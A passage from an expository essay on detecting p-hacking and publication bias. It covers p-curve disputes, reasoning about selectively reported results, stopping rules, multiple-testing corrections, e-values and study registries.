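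Across 14 disciplines, Head and colleagues found about 2,590 p-values in the lower range and 3,120 (54.6%) in the upper range. In medicine, the counts were 1,477 and 1,785. The excess of about 530 across all disciplines is only half a percent of the roughly 111,000 significant p-values in the sample. About three quarters of the significant p-values were below 0.025, so Head's team concluded that p-hacking was widespread but weak compared with the real effects researchers were studying.

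The rise depends on how one handles rounding. Hartgerink (2017), in *Reanalyzing Head et al. (2015)*, pointed out that many papers give p-values to two decimal places, which creates spikes at 0.04 and 0.05. The original ranges left out both spikes as well as 0.045. With 0.045 included, and every p-value counted instead of one per paper, the lower range has 20,114 p-values and the upper one 18,132. This comparison is uneven, as Hartgerink acknowledges, because at three decimal places the lower range now has five possible values and the upper one four. The upper range still has more results per possible value.

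Hartgerink's comparison of the two spikes is more persuasive. It finds 26,047 results at or just below 0.04 and 18,664 at or just below 0.05, so only 41.7% are in the upper group. Some of the shortage may arise because researchers tend to write "p < 0.05" instead of an exact value, and the analysis excludes those reports. Hartgerink estimates that this tendency is about 1.25 times as strong near 0.05 as near 0.04. Correcting for it would raise the share to about 47%, which is still below half, so the evidence for a bump is weak.

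The reassuring part of Head and colleagues' conclusion is also doubtful. Bishop and Thompson (2016, *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining*) read 30 of the psychology papers in the sample and found that many of the p-values did not come from tests of the main hypothesis. For example, one paper on how music affects verbal learning reported p < 0.001 for the finding that people learned something. Such results make the p-curve steep without showing that the papers' new claims are true.

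Bishop and Thompson also simulated researchers who measure several outcomes and report only a significant one. If there is no effect and the outcomes are uncorrelated, the p-curve stays flat. Correlated outcomes produce a slight rise towards 0.05. But even if every researcher did this with eight outcomes correlated at 0.8, and no effect was real, about 30,000 studies would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

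Economics has a similar dispute. Abel Brodeur and three colleagues collected 50,078 tests from 641 papers published in three leading journals between 2005 and 2011. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05, and estimated that the surplus made up 10% to 20% of the marginally significant tests. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2019), in *Detecting p-hacking*, reanalysed the data and found 427 results with a test statistic of exactly 2 (p = 0.046). Rounding easily produces a statistic of exactly 2, for example when a paper reports an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01.

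Elliott and colleagues then replaced the rounded values with random values consistent with the rounding. None of their six tests found p-hacking in the full set, even at the lenient 10% level, but one did when they used only one result per paper. When they reanalysed Head's data after similar treatment, their more sensitive tests still found irregularities in medicine, biology and engineering. The tests no longer found them with one p-value per paper, perhaps because the samples were then too small.

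In organisational research, *Tempest in a teacup* (Gupta and Bosco, 2023) uses exact p-values calculated from more than a million correlations, which avoids the problem of rounded p-values. Counts near the cutoff pointed to p-hacking in 12 of 18 data sets, but only three of these 12 results were significant. Gupta and Bosco concluded that p-hacking was detectable but small. None of these studies can measure p-hacking that leaves no bump in the p-values near the cutoff.

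### Which shapes rule out honest reporting

In the same paper, Elliott and colleagues worked out what a p-curve can look like if every researcher reports one planned test. They allowed for any mixture of true effects, since nobody knows how large the effects in a field are. For most common tests, the curve can't rise or jump between 0 and 1. For tests based on the normal curve, it must also fall steeply at first and then level off, and its height at each point has a limit. Near 0.05, for example, p-values can be at most about 3.4 times as common as they would be with no effect, whatever the mixture of true effects.

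These rules can expose some selection that leaves no bump. If researchers each run 20 studies of a useless drug and report only the smallest p-value, values near 0.05 are 7.5 times as common as in single studies, well above the maximum the rules allow. But a reader can calculate this frequency only if the non-significant reports are also available. If journals publish only results below 0.05, the maximum has to be 20 times higher, and the selected results fall far below it.

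*The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2022) considers the reverse of Pires and Branco's rule. A researcher who gets p above 0.05 repeats the study once and reports the smaller value. If there is no effect, values below 0.05 become 1.95 times as common as in single studies and remain evenly spread, while values just above 0.05 become 1.90 times as common. The frequency of reported p-values therefore never rises as p increases, and the jump at 0.05 is tiny. Comparing the counts within 0.005 on either side of the cutoff would take about 1.5 million studies to have an 80% chance of detecting the jump.

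The jump is much larger when the theory is true, which makes repetition easier to detect. In a one-sided test with 64% power, the rule multiplies the frequency of reported p-values by 1.36 just below 0.05 and by 0.72 just above it, because most experiments that fail the first time succeed on the second.

Elliott and colleagues also simulated collections of 5,000 p-values in which no effect was real and half the researchers p-hacked by trying different control variables. The table gives each test's chance of detecting a problem. A test with no ability to detect one would still flag about 5% of collections by chance.

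| What the researchers did | Counts in two neighbouring ranges | Test for a jump at 0.05 | Test combining several shape rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched until p was below 0.05 | 8% | 26% | 70% |
| Tried everything and reported the smallest p | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Reported the smallest p, and journals published only a tenth of non-significant results | 3% | 95% | 99.9% |

The tests almost never detect researchers who search thoroughly for the lowest p-value unless journals reject non-significant papers. Even then, the tests mostly detect the journals' behaviour. A positive test result is therefore evidence of some kind of selection, though not necessarily of p-hacking, and a negative one is weak evidence that researchers reported honestly.

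*When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) compared eight tests, including the p-curve test and six from Elliott and colleagues, in simulations based on real medical trials. Only one, a new "projection test", detected p-hacking reasonably often without raising too many false alarms.

### The dispute over the p-curve test

Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, recommend that researchers stop using the p-curve test, partly because it is sensitive to results close to the cutoff. Three studies with z-values of 4, 3.4 and 1.964 pass as evidence of a real effect, with a combined p-value of 0.048. Rounding the last z-value to 1.96 raises the combined p-value to 0.198. The test divides each p-value by 0.05, so a p-value just below 0.05 becomes almost 1. Converting that to the normal curve gives a very large number, which can cancel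 strong evidence from the other studies.

They raise three other statistical objections:

- Making one study's result stronger can weaken the overall conclusion. The full procedure includes a second test of the values below 0.025, and a result that moves just under that cutoff counts heavily against an effect.
- The test is "inadmissible", which means that some other test is at least as powerful in every situation and more powerful in some.
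- When studies differ in power, the accompanying estimate of average power can be wrong even with unlimited data. In their example, the true average is 66% and the estimate is 87%.

Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, accepts that the test can have all four properties but argues that they seldom matter. A study with 35% power has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of producing a p-value between 0.04988 and 0.05. When he added a value of 0.04988 to simulated sets of about ten studies, the test's power fell by 0.1% to 5%. When he lowered every p-value by 0.001, the conclusion moved in the wrong direction in at most 2.8% of simulations. The p-curve software also shows how the result changes without the most extreme values, so a user can see whether one study is responsible for the result.

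This answers the objection about sensitivity well, at least for users who check that part of the output. The argument about average power is less settled. Simonsohn reports a simulation with widely varying power in which the estimate was off by only about 1%, and attributes the larger errors to a few studies with very high power, but real literatures may well include such studies. Replication Index's *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026), which favours a rival method, reports that the p-curve predicted a 91% success rate for the Open Science Collaboration's replications, but only 36% succeeded. Faulty or underpowered replications may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

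Morey and Davis-Stober's most important objection is about interpretation, and Simonsohn's reply doesn't address it. The null hypothesis of the p-curve test is that none of the studies has a real effect. Rejecting it shows only that at least one does, but researchers often take it as evidence that a whole literature is sound. Of the 270 p-curve analyses that Morey and Davis-Stober reviewed, 84% found what the test's inventors call "evidential value". If one study in a set of 50 examined a large real effect, the test could give this result even though the other 49 were worthless.

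### Different histories with the same p-values

Better tests would help, but some different histories of experiments produce the same p-values. No analysis of the significant p-values, however many there are, can show whether one researcher kept repeating an experiment until it succeeded or many teams ran it and left their failures unpublished.

Altered data can be equally hard to recognise. Suppose someone runs trials of a useless drug and shifts every estimate one standard error in its favour. The p-values will have the same distribution as those from honest trials of a drug with a real effect of that size. An excess-significance test that estimates power from the reported effects will not detect the alteration, and the p-curve test will tend to indicate that the drug works.

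Selection alone can be almost as misleading. If researchers always report the smallest of 20 p-values for a useless drug, 28% of the significant ones are below 0.01 and 13% are between 0.04 and 0.05. For honest studies of a real effect with 17% power, the figures are 34% and 13%. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is about 0.06, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need around 500 significant p-values for its rejection limit to fall that low. With enough results from the useless drug, a p-curve analysis would wrongly rule out selection as the only explanation. The second test, of values below 0.025, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the curve for the useless drug still falls by 38% between 0 and 0.025.

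The same thing happened in the test of fit, where repeating experiments that gave poor results made the p-values for the 0.45 coin look almost like honestly reported ones for a fair coin. A reader needs information beyond the p-values to tell such cases apart. In the antidepressant trials, the published p-values could show that there were too many successes, but readers needed the FDA's records to distinguish the trials that went unpublished from those published as if they were positive.

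## What a reader should conclude from a selected report

A reader who knows or can guess the rule a researcher used to select a result can allow for that selection. Suppose an experimenter reports that a coin passed a test of fairness. The evidence is that an experimenter following this rule reported a pass, so the reader should work out how probable that report would be if the theory that the coin is fair were true, and how probable it would be if a rival theory were true. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the reader's earlier odds on the theory by this ratio gives the new odds.

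The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Someone tosses it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. What you should conclude depends on how the speaker chose those tosses:

- If the speaker picked the three tosses before seeing any results, the report favours the heads-biased coin by 8 to 1.
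- If the speaker names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, it favours that coin by only 1.4 to 1, because even the tails-biased coin gives three or more heads 70% of the time.
- If the speaker names every head, the other seven tosses were tails, and the report favours the tails-biased coin by 16 to 1.

### The odds after several attempts

The table applies this to both kinds of test. In the test of fit, the theory is that a coin is fair, the rival is that it lands heads 45% of the time, and each run has 1,000 tosses. In the test for an effect, each study has 80% power if the effect is real.

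| Report | Probability if the theory is true | Probability if it is false | Odds in favour of the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit: the only run passed | 95% | 11% | 8.4 to 1 |
| Fit: the better of two passed | 99.75% | 21% | 4.7 to 1 |
| Fit: the best of ten passed | almost 100% | 70% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Fit: the best of 25 passed | almost 100% | 95% | 1.05 to 1 |
| Effect: the only study was significant | 80% | 5% | 16 to 1 |
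| Effect: one of up to five was | 99.97% | 23% | 4.4 to 1 |
| Effect: one of up to twenty was | almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 to 1 |

If one in ten of the effects that researchers look for is real, a significant result from a single study raises the probability that the effect is real from 10% to 64%. If the researcher was prepared to run five studies, the probability rises only to 33%, and with twenty, only to 15%. Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence, and these figures support the warning. With five studies, the result favors a real effect by 4.4 to 1 instead of 16 to 1, which should still make the reader somewhat more confident in it.

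Larger samples help only in the test of fit. With 2,500 tosses per run, a pass in the best of ten runs favours the fair coin by about 90 to 1. In the test for an effect, even perfect power would raise the odds for a single study to only 20 to 1, and would barely change the odds for five and twenty studies.

Selection also makes an unfavourable report more damaging to the theory. If the only run of 1,000 tosses fails the test, the result favours the 0.45 coin by 18 to 1. If the better of two runs fails, then both failed, and the odds rise to more than 300 to 1.

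A reader who sees the number of heads can learn much more than one who sees only the word "pass". The next table shows which coin the reported count favours under three rules.

| Heads in 1,000 tosses | Only run | Best of ten runs | First run to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 2.8 to 1 for the fair coin | 400,000 to 1 for the 0.45 coin | 3 to 1 for the 0.45 coin |
| 490 | 20 to 1 for the fair coin | 14 to 1 for the 0.45 coin | 2.4 to 1 for the fair coin |
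| 500 | 150 to 1 for the fair coin | 140 to 1 for the fair coin | 18 to 1 for the fair coin |

A count of 480 heads passes the test, with a p-value of 0.21. But the best of ten runs with a fair coin will be within ten heads of 500 about 99.9% of the time, so an experimenter whose best count in ten runs is 480 almost certainly doesn't have a fair coin. If the experimenter instead stops at the first pass, there is always a pass to report. The reader then learns nothing from the fact that a run passed, but can still learn from the count, because when a coin with a 0.45 chance of heads passes, its count is usually near the cutoff.

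### When the number of attempts is unknown

Readers seldom know how many attempts a researcher was prepared to make. They can still guess how likely each number is and use those guesses as weights to average the probability of the report, once assuming the theory is true and once assuming it is false. The final odds must be calculated from these two averages, not by averaging the odds for each number of attempts.

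Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a researcher planned a single study, but allows a 10% chance that the researcher would have run up to twenty. If the effect is real, the probability of a significant report is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 100% = 82%. If there is no effect, it is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 64% = 10.9%. A significant report is therefore 7.5 times as likely if the effect is real, compared with 16 times for a researcher known to have planned one study. Averaging the ratios for the two kinds of researcher would give 14.6, which overstates the evidence.

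A small suspicion that a researcher would have kept running studies matters this much because persistent researchers produce many of the false positives. If there is no effect, 59% of the significant reports in this example come from the 10% of researchers who would have run up to twenty studies. The calculation assumes that persistence is independent of whether the effect is real.

### Stopping rules when the report is complete

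Statisticians disagree about whether the researcher's plan still matters when the report leaves nothing out. In *Beautiful Probability* (2008), Yudkowsky retells a case from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Two medical researchers each treat 100 patients and cure 70. One had planned to treat 100 patients, while the other had planned to continue until the cure rate was definitely above 60%. Jaynes and Yudkowsky think we should draw the same conclusion from both results.

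A p-value depends on the scientist's plan for collecting data as well as on the data. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, gives the example of a scientist who catches 12 fruit flies, nine with white eyes and three with red, and tests whether the two colours are equally common. The p-value is 0.07 if the scientist planned to catch 12 flies, but 0.03 if the plan was to stop at the third red-eyed fly. Under both plans, the likelihood ratio is 4.8 to 1 in favour of a population with three quarters white-eyed flies over one with equal numbers of each colour.

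According to the likelihood principle, likelihood ratios contain all the evidence that data provide about the hypotheses, so the stopping rule is irrelevant once the data are in. A researcher may even stop because of tiredness or lack of money. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* quotes the statistician L. J. Savage recalling that he thought this idea "patently wrong" in 1952 and later found it "patently right".

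Error statisticians, who judge evidence by how often a method would go wrong, reject the principle. Mayo (2025) argues in *Severe Testing* that data support a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. A researcher who keeps adding data until p falls below 0.05 will eventually reject a true null hypothesis, so the rejection is poor evidence by this standard, even if the report includes every observation.

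Mayo makes the same complaint about a researcher who searches a failed trial for a subgroup that benefited. The likelihood ratio for that subgroup is the same whether the researcher chose it before or after seeing the data. A Bayesian can reply that such a subgroup effect was improbable to begin with. Mayo answers that the problem is the test's poor ability to find errors, not how believable the claim is. The Bayesian reply also depends on readers judging the claim as sceptically as they would have before seeing the result.

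### Why both sides object to hidden runs

The probability of a complete report is the probability of the observations under the theory, multiplied by the probability that the researcher would stop at that point given those observations. The second probability is the same under every theory because the researcher decides when to stop without knowing which theory is true. It therefore cancels out of the likelihood ratio.

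When the researcher hides runs, the reader has to add up the probabilities of all the hidden results that could have led to the same report. That total depends on which theory is true, so it doesn't cancel out of the likelihood ratio. This is why a pass in the best of ten runs favors the theory by 1.4 to 1 rather than 8.4 to 1. If a reader uses 8.4 to 1, someone who accepts the likelihood principle objects that it comes from the wrong likelihood, and Mayo objects that the test had little chance of exposing a false theory.

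Disclosing a failed run can reverse which theory the evidence favours. Suppose the experimenter with 1,000 tosses per run admits that one run failed before the next one passed. The failure favours the 0.45 coin by 18 to 1 and the pass favours the fair coin by 8.4 to 1, so together they favour the 0.45 coin by 2.1 to 1. Under the likelihood principle, it doesn't matter whether the experimenter had planned two runs or would have continued until one passed.

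Some readers of *Beautiful Probability* objected that Jaynes's second researcher would have published nothing without a success, so others like him might still be treating patients. They are right that the lack of reports from such researchers would be evidence, but it would be evidence about the other trials and wouldn't change what the results from these 100 patients show.

The choice of stopping rule can also reveal what the researcher knows, so *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) qualifies the claim that Bayesians can ignore stopping rules. If a researcher with inside knowledge planned to keep testing for unusually long because the drug had looked weak, a Bayesian should take that into account. *The likelihood principle and the reliability of experiments* (1999) argues that, before an experiment begins, Bayesians and frequentists should both reject some plans for optional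 stopping, because those plans distinguish poorly between hypotheses.

### How often optional stopping can mislead a Bayesian

Optional stopping can't guarantee a misleading conclusion for a Bayesian who has fixed the rival theories in advance and sees all the data. D. Kerridge proved this in 1963, and *Derivation of Kerridge's law* (Fowlie, 2021) gives a short version of the proof.

Suppose a reader starts with even odds between the fair coin and the 0.45 coin, and the coin is really the 0.45 one. An experimenter reports every toss and stops only when the reader's probability for the 0.45 coin has fallen to 5% or less. Every sequence of tosses at which the experimenter can stop must then be at least 19 times as probable with the fair coin as with the 0.45 coin. The probabilities of these sequences with the fair coin add up to at most 1, so the actual chance of ever stopping is at most 1/19,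 or about 5.3%.

The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls to p is at most p/(1 − p) times the prior odds in favour of the false theories. This holds for any stopping rule, and an experimenter who waits for the probability to fall that far will usually go on tossing forever.

Mayo points out that the bound is limited to two exact hypotheses chosen in advance. Fowlie's proof goes a little further, allowing the false side to be a mixture of hypotheses if the reader fixes their weights beforehand. But the bound gives no protection if the reader compares the null hypothesis with whatever rival fits the data best. A result z standard errors from the null then favours the rival by a factor of exp(z²/2), which is 6.8 to 1 at the 5% level, and optional stopping can make z as large as the experimenter likes.

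Fletcher objects that a method can be unreliable without being certain to mislead. In one of his examples, half of the flies in a population have white eyes, and a scientist catches flies until the data favour a share of 60% over 50%, or until seven are caught. The data end up favouring the false hypothesis 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the scientist always catches seven. Because they never favour it by more than 1.2 to 1, a Bayesian would be misled often but only slightly. Someone who recorded only which hypothesis the data favoured would not know how weak the evidence was.

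The bound also fails if the experimenter hides data. With the 0.45 coin, about 0.6% of separate runs of 1,000 tosses favour the fair coin by 19 to 1 or more. An experimenter who keeps starting new runs will eventually get one of these, and a reader who thinks it was the only run will be badly misled.

### Communities that hear only the favourable studies

*Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* proves that the expected probability of the true hypothesis is never lower after seeing evidence than before, so a reader who allows correctly for selection will not, on average, move away from the truth. This holds only if the reader uses the right likelihoods. Suppose the 0.45 coin is the real one, the reader initially gives it a 50% probability, and the experimenter reports the best of ten runs. A reader who knows this rule will on average raise that probability to 59%, while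 one who thinks there was a single run will on average lower it to 36%.

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated what happens when a whole community gets selected results. They based their model on the American tobacco industry, which from 1954 promoted independent research that suited it, funded its own studies, and published only the favourable ones.

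In the model, an old treatment works half the time and a new one works slightly more often. Scientists test whichever they think is better, share their results with some or all of their colleagues, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers do no research and start out doubting the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who passes on only the studies in which the new treatment did badly. All the studies are real and the scientists are honest, but in many of the simulations the scientists correctly settled on the new treatment while the policy makers became almost certain that the old one was better.

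Larger studies give a propagandist fewer misleading results to report. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, it fails more often than it succeeds in 26% of studies with 10 patients, 13% of those with 100, and fewer than 0.1% of those with 1,000. If 20 scientists each test it on 10 patients per study, a policy maker in the model has to hear directly from at least 16 of them for the honest reports to outweigh the propagandist's on average. With 100 patients per study, hearing from two is enough.

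More scientists don't necessarily help. If policy makers listen to only a fixed number of them, the rest mainly supply the propagandist with more unfavourable studies. But if the propagandist has to run its own studies, extra scientists only add honest evidence. This propagandist, like the experimenter with a fixed number of tosses, does best by splitting the work into the smallest possible studies. With 1,000 patients and one patient per study, the new treatment will fail in about 450 studies, and the propagandist can publish only those.

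Selection can have a similar effect even when nobody intends to deceive. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one study from each side in every round, the policy makers were slower to accept the better treatment.

The policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' model, whom they describe as updating rationally, treat the propagandist's studies as if nobody had selected them. A more suspicious reader who knew how many studies were run could learn the truth from the number the propagandist shared. With 20 studies of 10 patients per round, the propagandist would have about five unfavourable studies to share if the new treatment works 55% of the time, and about ten if it works 45% of the time. The model is therefore better evidence of how selection affects trusting readers than of how it affects suspicious ones.

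### Silence as bad news

Economists have studied readers who are as suspicious as possible. Suppose ten restaurants have different hygiene scores, from 1 to 10, and each can prove its score or say nothing. If customers assume that a silent restaurant has an average score of 5.5, every restaurant with a 6 or more will reveal its score. The silent ones now average 3, so those with 4 and 5 reveal theirs too. This continues until only the worst restaurant is left, and it gains nothing by revealing its score. *Disclosure models* (Jiang, 2025) gives two conditions for this result, known as unravelling: the audience knows that the sender has the information, and disclosure costs nothing.

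In practice, unravelling is often incomplete. Bond and Zeng (2018) mention a study in which restaurants with the best hygiene ratings didn't display them, while those with somewhat lower ratings did, to stand out from worse ones, so silence was not always bad news. Jin, Martin and Luca (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory game where disclosure was free and receivers knew the senders had the information. Senders still withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence.

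Research fails to meet Jiang's conditions in two ways. Writing up a study takes work, so a researcher may stay silent about a result that is merely dull. More importantly, readers often don't know that a study took place. If they know a researcher ran a study with 80% power and would have published a success, silence favours "no effect" by 95% to 20%, or 4.75 to 1. If they think there is only a 10% chance that anyone ran the study, silence favours "no effect" by 1.08 to 1.

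## Corrections and rules that count every attempt

Suppose a researcher runs k independent studies of a useless drug and tells readers about all of them. The smallest of the k p-values is below x with probability 1 − (1 − x)^k. To keep the false-positive rate at 5%, a reader can set this equal to 0.05 and solve for x:

x = 1 − 0.95^(1/k).

To keep the chance of at least one false positive at 5%, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0253 with two studies, 0.0051 with ten and 0.0026 with twenty. Statisticians call this the Šidák correction. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. It gives nearly the same thresholds (0.005 for ten studies) and keeps that chance at or below 5% even if the tests share data. In that case it is stricter than necessary, because ten analyses of one data set are less likely to produce a false positive than ten separate studies.

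The correction substantially reduces power if only one of the many effects tested for is real. Suppose a drug affects one of ten outcomes, and the trial has 80% power to detect that effect at the 5% level. At the corrected level, it has only 50% power.

### Combining all the p-values

The corrected threshold uses only the smallest p-value, whereas Fisher's method multiplies all the p-values together and calculates how often a product that small would occur if there were no effect.

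When p is uniform, −ln p behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once per unit of time on average. For three studies, the sum of these terms, L, behaves like the waiting time for the third event. The third event comes later than L only if at most two events happen before then, which has probability

e^(−L) × (1 + L + L²/2).

Suppose three trials of a drug give p-values of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.15, each from a one-sided test for a reduction in blood pressure. Their product is 0.0006, so L is 7.42 and Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.0006 × (1 + 7.42 + 27.52) = 0.022. Correcting the smallest p-value for three attempts would give 1 − 0.96³ = 0.115. The combined result is much stronger evidence than the corrected one because it also uses the other two trials, which give some evidence that the drug works. If their p-values had been 0.60 and 0.90, the corrected smallest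 p-value would still be 0.115, but Fisher's method would give 0.26.

Fisher's method gives a small trial as much weight as a large one. When the trials all measure the same thing, pooling the raw data is usually better.

Neither method works if the researcher hides k. A reader who corrects for five studies when the researcher ran twenty will get a false positive 18.5% of the time. Fisher's method can do even worse, because any two p-values below 0.05 combine to less than 0.018. A researcher who hides the failures and submits two successes therefore always gets a significant combined result, whether or not the drug works.

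### A threshold for researchers who keep trying

If a journal corrects for a typical number of attempts, the stricter threshold gives researchers a reason to make more. McCloskey and Michaillat (2022), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, look for a threshold that allows for this reaction. They use the model described earlier, in which a researcher repeats an experiment until a result is significant or the resources run out. The model assumes that significant results bring greater rewards than non-significant ones. It also assumes that each experiment uses a new sample of the same size, so the results are independent, and that the researcher has the same probability, γ, of finishing each one.

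Let s be the probability that one experiment on a useless drug passes the threshold, and R the probability that the reported result does. Once the first experiment is finished, it passes with probability s. If it doesn't, the researcher finishes another with probability γ and is back in the same position. So R = s + (1 − s)γR, which gives R = s/[1 − γ(1 − s)]. Setting R to 0.05 and solving for s gives the threshold:

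s = 0.05 × (1 − γ)/(1 − 0.05γ).

With γ = 80%, their estimate for medicine, a p-value has to be below 0.0104, about one fifth of the usual level. A result then has to be at least 2.56 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The table shows other values of γ. The last row and the last column are additions. The last column shows the false-positive rate if a journal divided 0.05 by the average number of experiments that researchers run at the usual 5% level, without allowing for how they would react to the stricter threshold.

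| Chance of finishing each experiment | Threshold for p | Standard errors from zero | Average experiments | False positives if the reaction is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0155 | 2.42 | 3.2 | 5.4% |
| 80% | 0.0104 | 2.56 | 4.8 | 5.7% |
| 90% | 0.0052 | 2.79 | 9.6 | 6.8% |
| 99% | 0.0005 | 3.47 | 95 | 23% |

The reaction to incentives, the new part of the model, makes little difference in medicine if γ is about 80%, but it matters a great deal where researchers can easily make many attempts. As γ approaches 100%, the threshold for p approaches zero, so no fixed threshold can stop someone with unlimited attempts. McCloskey and Michaillat infer that standards should be higher for well-funded teams and for fields where online surveys have made data easy to collect.

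The threshold still keeps false positives below 5% in extensions of the model that relax some of its assumptions and let researchers pool data between attempts, remove outliers or try different regressions. This is because overlapping attempts succeed less often than independent ones.

This protection makes it harder for honest researchers to detect real effects. A single planned study with 80% power at the 5% level has about 60% power at the new threshold, and would need 47% more participants to regain 80%. The stricter threshold also makes published effects more exaggerated. In the earlier example of a drug that lowers blood pressure by 3 mmHg, the average reported reduction in small trials that reached significance in the right direction was 7.5 mmHg. With the new threshold, it would be 9 mmHg.

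### Planned looks at growing data

Researchers who want to check their data as they accumulate can plan the checks and use the same stricter threshold for all of them. The table compares the thresholds for separate studies with those for equally spaced checks of one growing sample. Both sets of thresholds keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

| Number of tests | Separate studies | Looks at one growing sample |
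|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0253 | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 0.0102 | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 0.0026 | 0.0075 |

The thresholds in the last column are less strict because successive looks share most of their data. Researchers can also set very strict thresholds for the early looks and keep most of the 5% error allowance for the end. With two looks, the O'Brien–Fleming design requires p below 0.005 halfway through and below 0.048 at the end, so the final test is almost as powerful as it would be without the earlier look. An alpha-spending function generalises this by setting how much of the allowance a trial may have used by each stage.

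These designs handle optional stopping well, but only if researchers follow the plan. If a trial uses up its allowance and just misses significance, adding more patients and testing again will push the error rate above 5%.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

E-values let researchers check their data as often as they like and stop at any time. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) defines an e-value as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is easiest to think of as money in a betting game.

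Suppose a sceptic doubts that a coin is fair and starts with $1. Before each toss, the sceptic bets 20% of their money on heads at even odds, so heads multiplies the money by 1.2 and tails by 0.8. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is 1, and the sceptic can't raise their expected total above $1 by choosing when to stop.

This limits how often the sceptic can get rich by luck. Suppose the sceptic plans to stop on reaching $20. If the sceptic reached $20 more than 5% of the time with a fair coin, the average holding would be more than 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is impossible. So the chance of reaching $20 is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the general result, Ville's inequality: if the null hypothesis is true, an e-value that researchers update as data arrive has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c.

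The multipliers are also likelihood ratios. A coin with a 0.6 chance of heads is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely as a fair coin to land heads, and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely to land tails. The sceptic's money is therefore the likelihood ratio between the two coins, and the 5% limit follows from the same reasoning as Kerridge's bound.

A test that allows stopping at any time is more conservative than an ordinary one. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, an ordinary test gives p = 0.046, but the sceptic has only 1.2^60 × 0.8^40 = $7.49. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) points out that one divided by an e-value is always a valid p-value, which here is 1/7.49 = 0.13.

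If the coin really lands heads 60% of the time, the sceptic's money grows by about 2% per toss and reaches $20 after about 150 tosses on average. With 152 tosses, an ordinary test for an excess of heads has 80% power, while the sceptic will have reached $20 a little under two thirds of the time. But the sceptic, unlike the ordinary tester, can keep tossing after that.

The size of the bets matters too. If the true chance of heads is 55%, a sceptic who bets 20% each time will slowly lose money even though the coin is biased. Bets of 10% would grow the money to $20 in about 600 tosses. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, similarly notes that the loss of power depends on how well the betting strategy matches the true effect and on how long monitoring continues.

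*Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) describes a simulation in which common tests for comparing forecasts, run at the 5% level, rejected the null hypothesis up to 15% of the time under optional stopping. In the paper's case study, however, e-values and ordinary p-values gave qualitatively the same results.

E-values also let researchers legitimately run another study in response to a disappointing one. The sceptic stakes the money left from one study on the next, and the final amount is still a valid e-value, provided that losses are carried over too. A sceptic who secretly starts twenty games with a fresh $1 each time has up to a 64% chance of reaching $20 in at least one of them, just as twenty studies have a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. If the sceptic shows all twenty games, a reader can average them. If one game ended at $20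 and the other nineteen at zero, the average is $1, which is no evidence.

E-values also fail if the researcher chooses the outcome, the subgroup or the exclusions after seeing the data, because that is like betting after the coin has landed. They let the researcher decide when to stop collecting data based on the results so far, but readers still need to know which studies and analyses the researcher started.

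### Registers of studies

Registration is meant to provide that list. In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues distinguish registration in medicine and economics, which mainly records that a study exists, from preregistration, which also fixes the hypotheses and analysis before the data are collected.

In medicine, the improved reporting of negative antidepressant trials is encouraging, though registration may not be the only cause.

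In *Beyond Publication Bias* (2026), Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues listed the hypotheses in randomised trials on the American Economic Association's registry and searched for the results eight to nine years later. They found no result for 58% of the hypotheses. Of the results they found, 64% were null, so the researchers who ran the trials had not hidden every null result.

Hoces de la Guardia and his co-authors then ran an experiment on the researchers. An email encouraging them to report had no effect on the share of results available. Sending them a partly completed results form raised that share by about six percentage points, and also offering money or a research assistant did not raise it further. The new results were null about as often as those already available.

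This suggests that researchers often leave out results because of failed projects, missing data or lack of time, not only because the results were unwelcome. The most common explanation they gave was that the intervention had gone ahead but there were no data. But the experiment recovered only a small part of the missing results, and the rest may be different. Readers can use a register to find out how many hypotheses there were, but they still can't see results that nobody reports.

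### Preregistered plans

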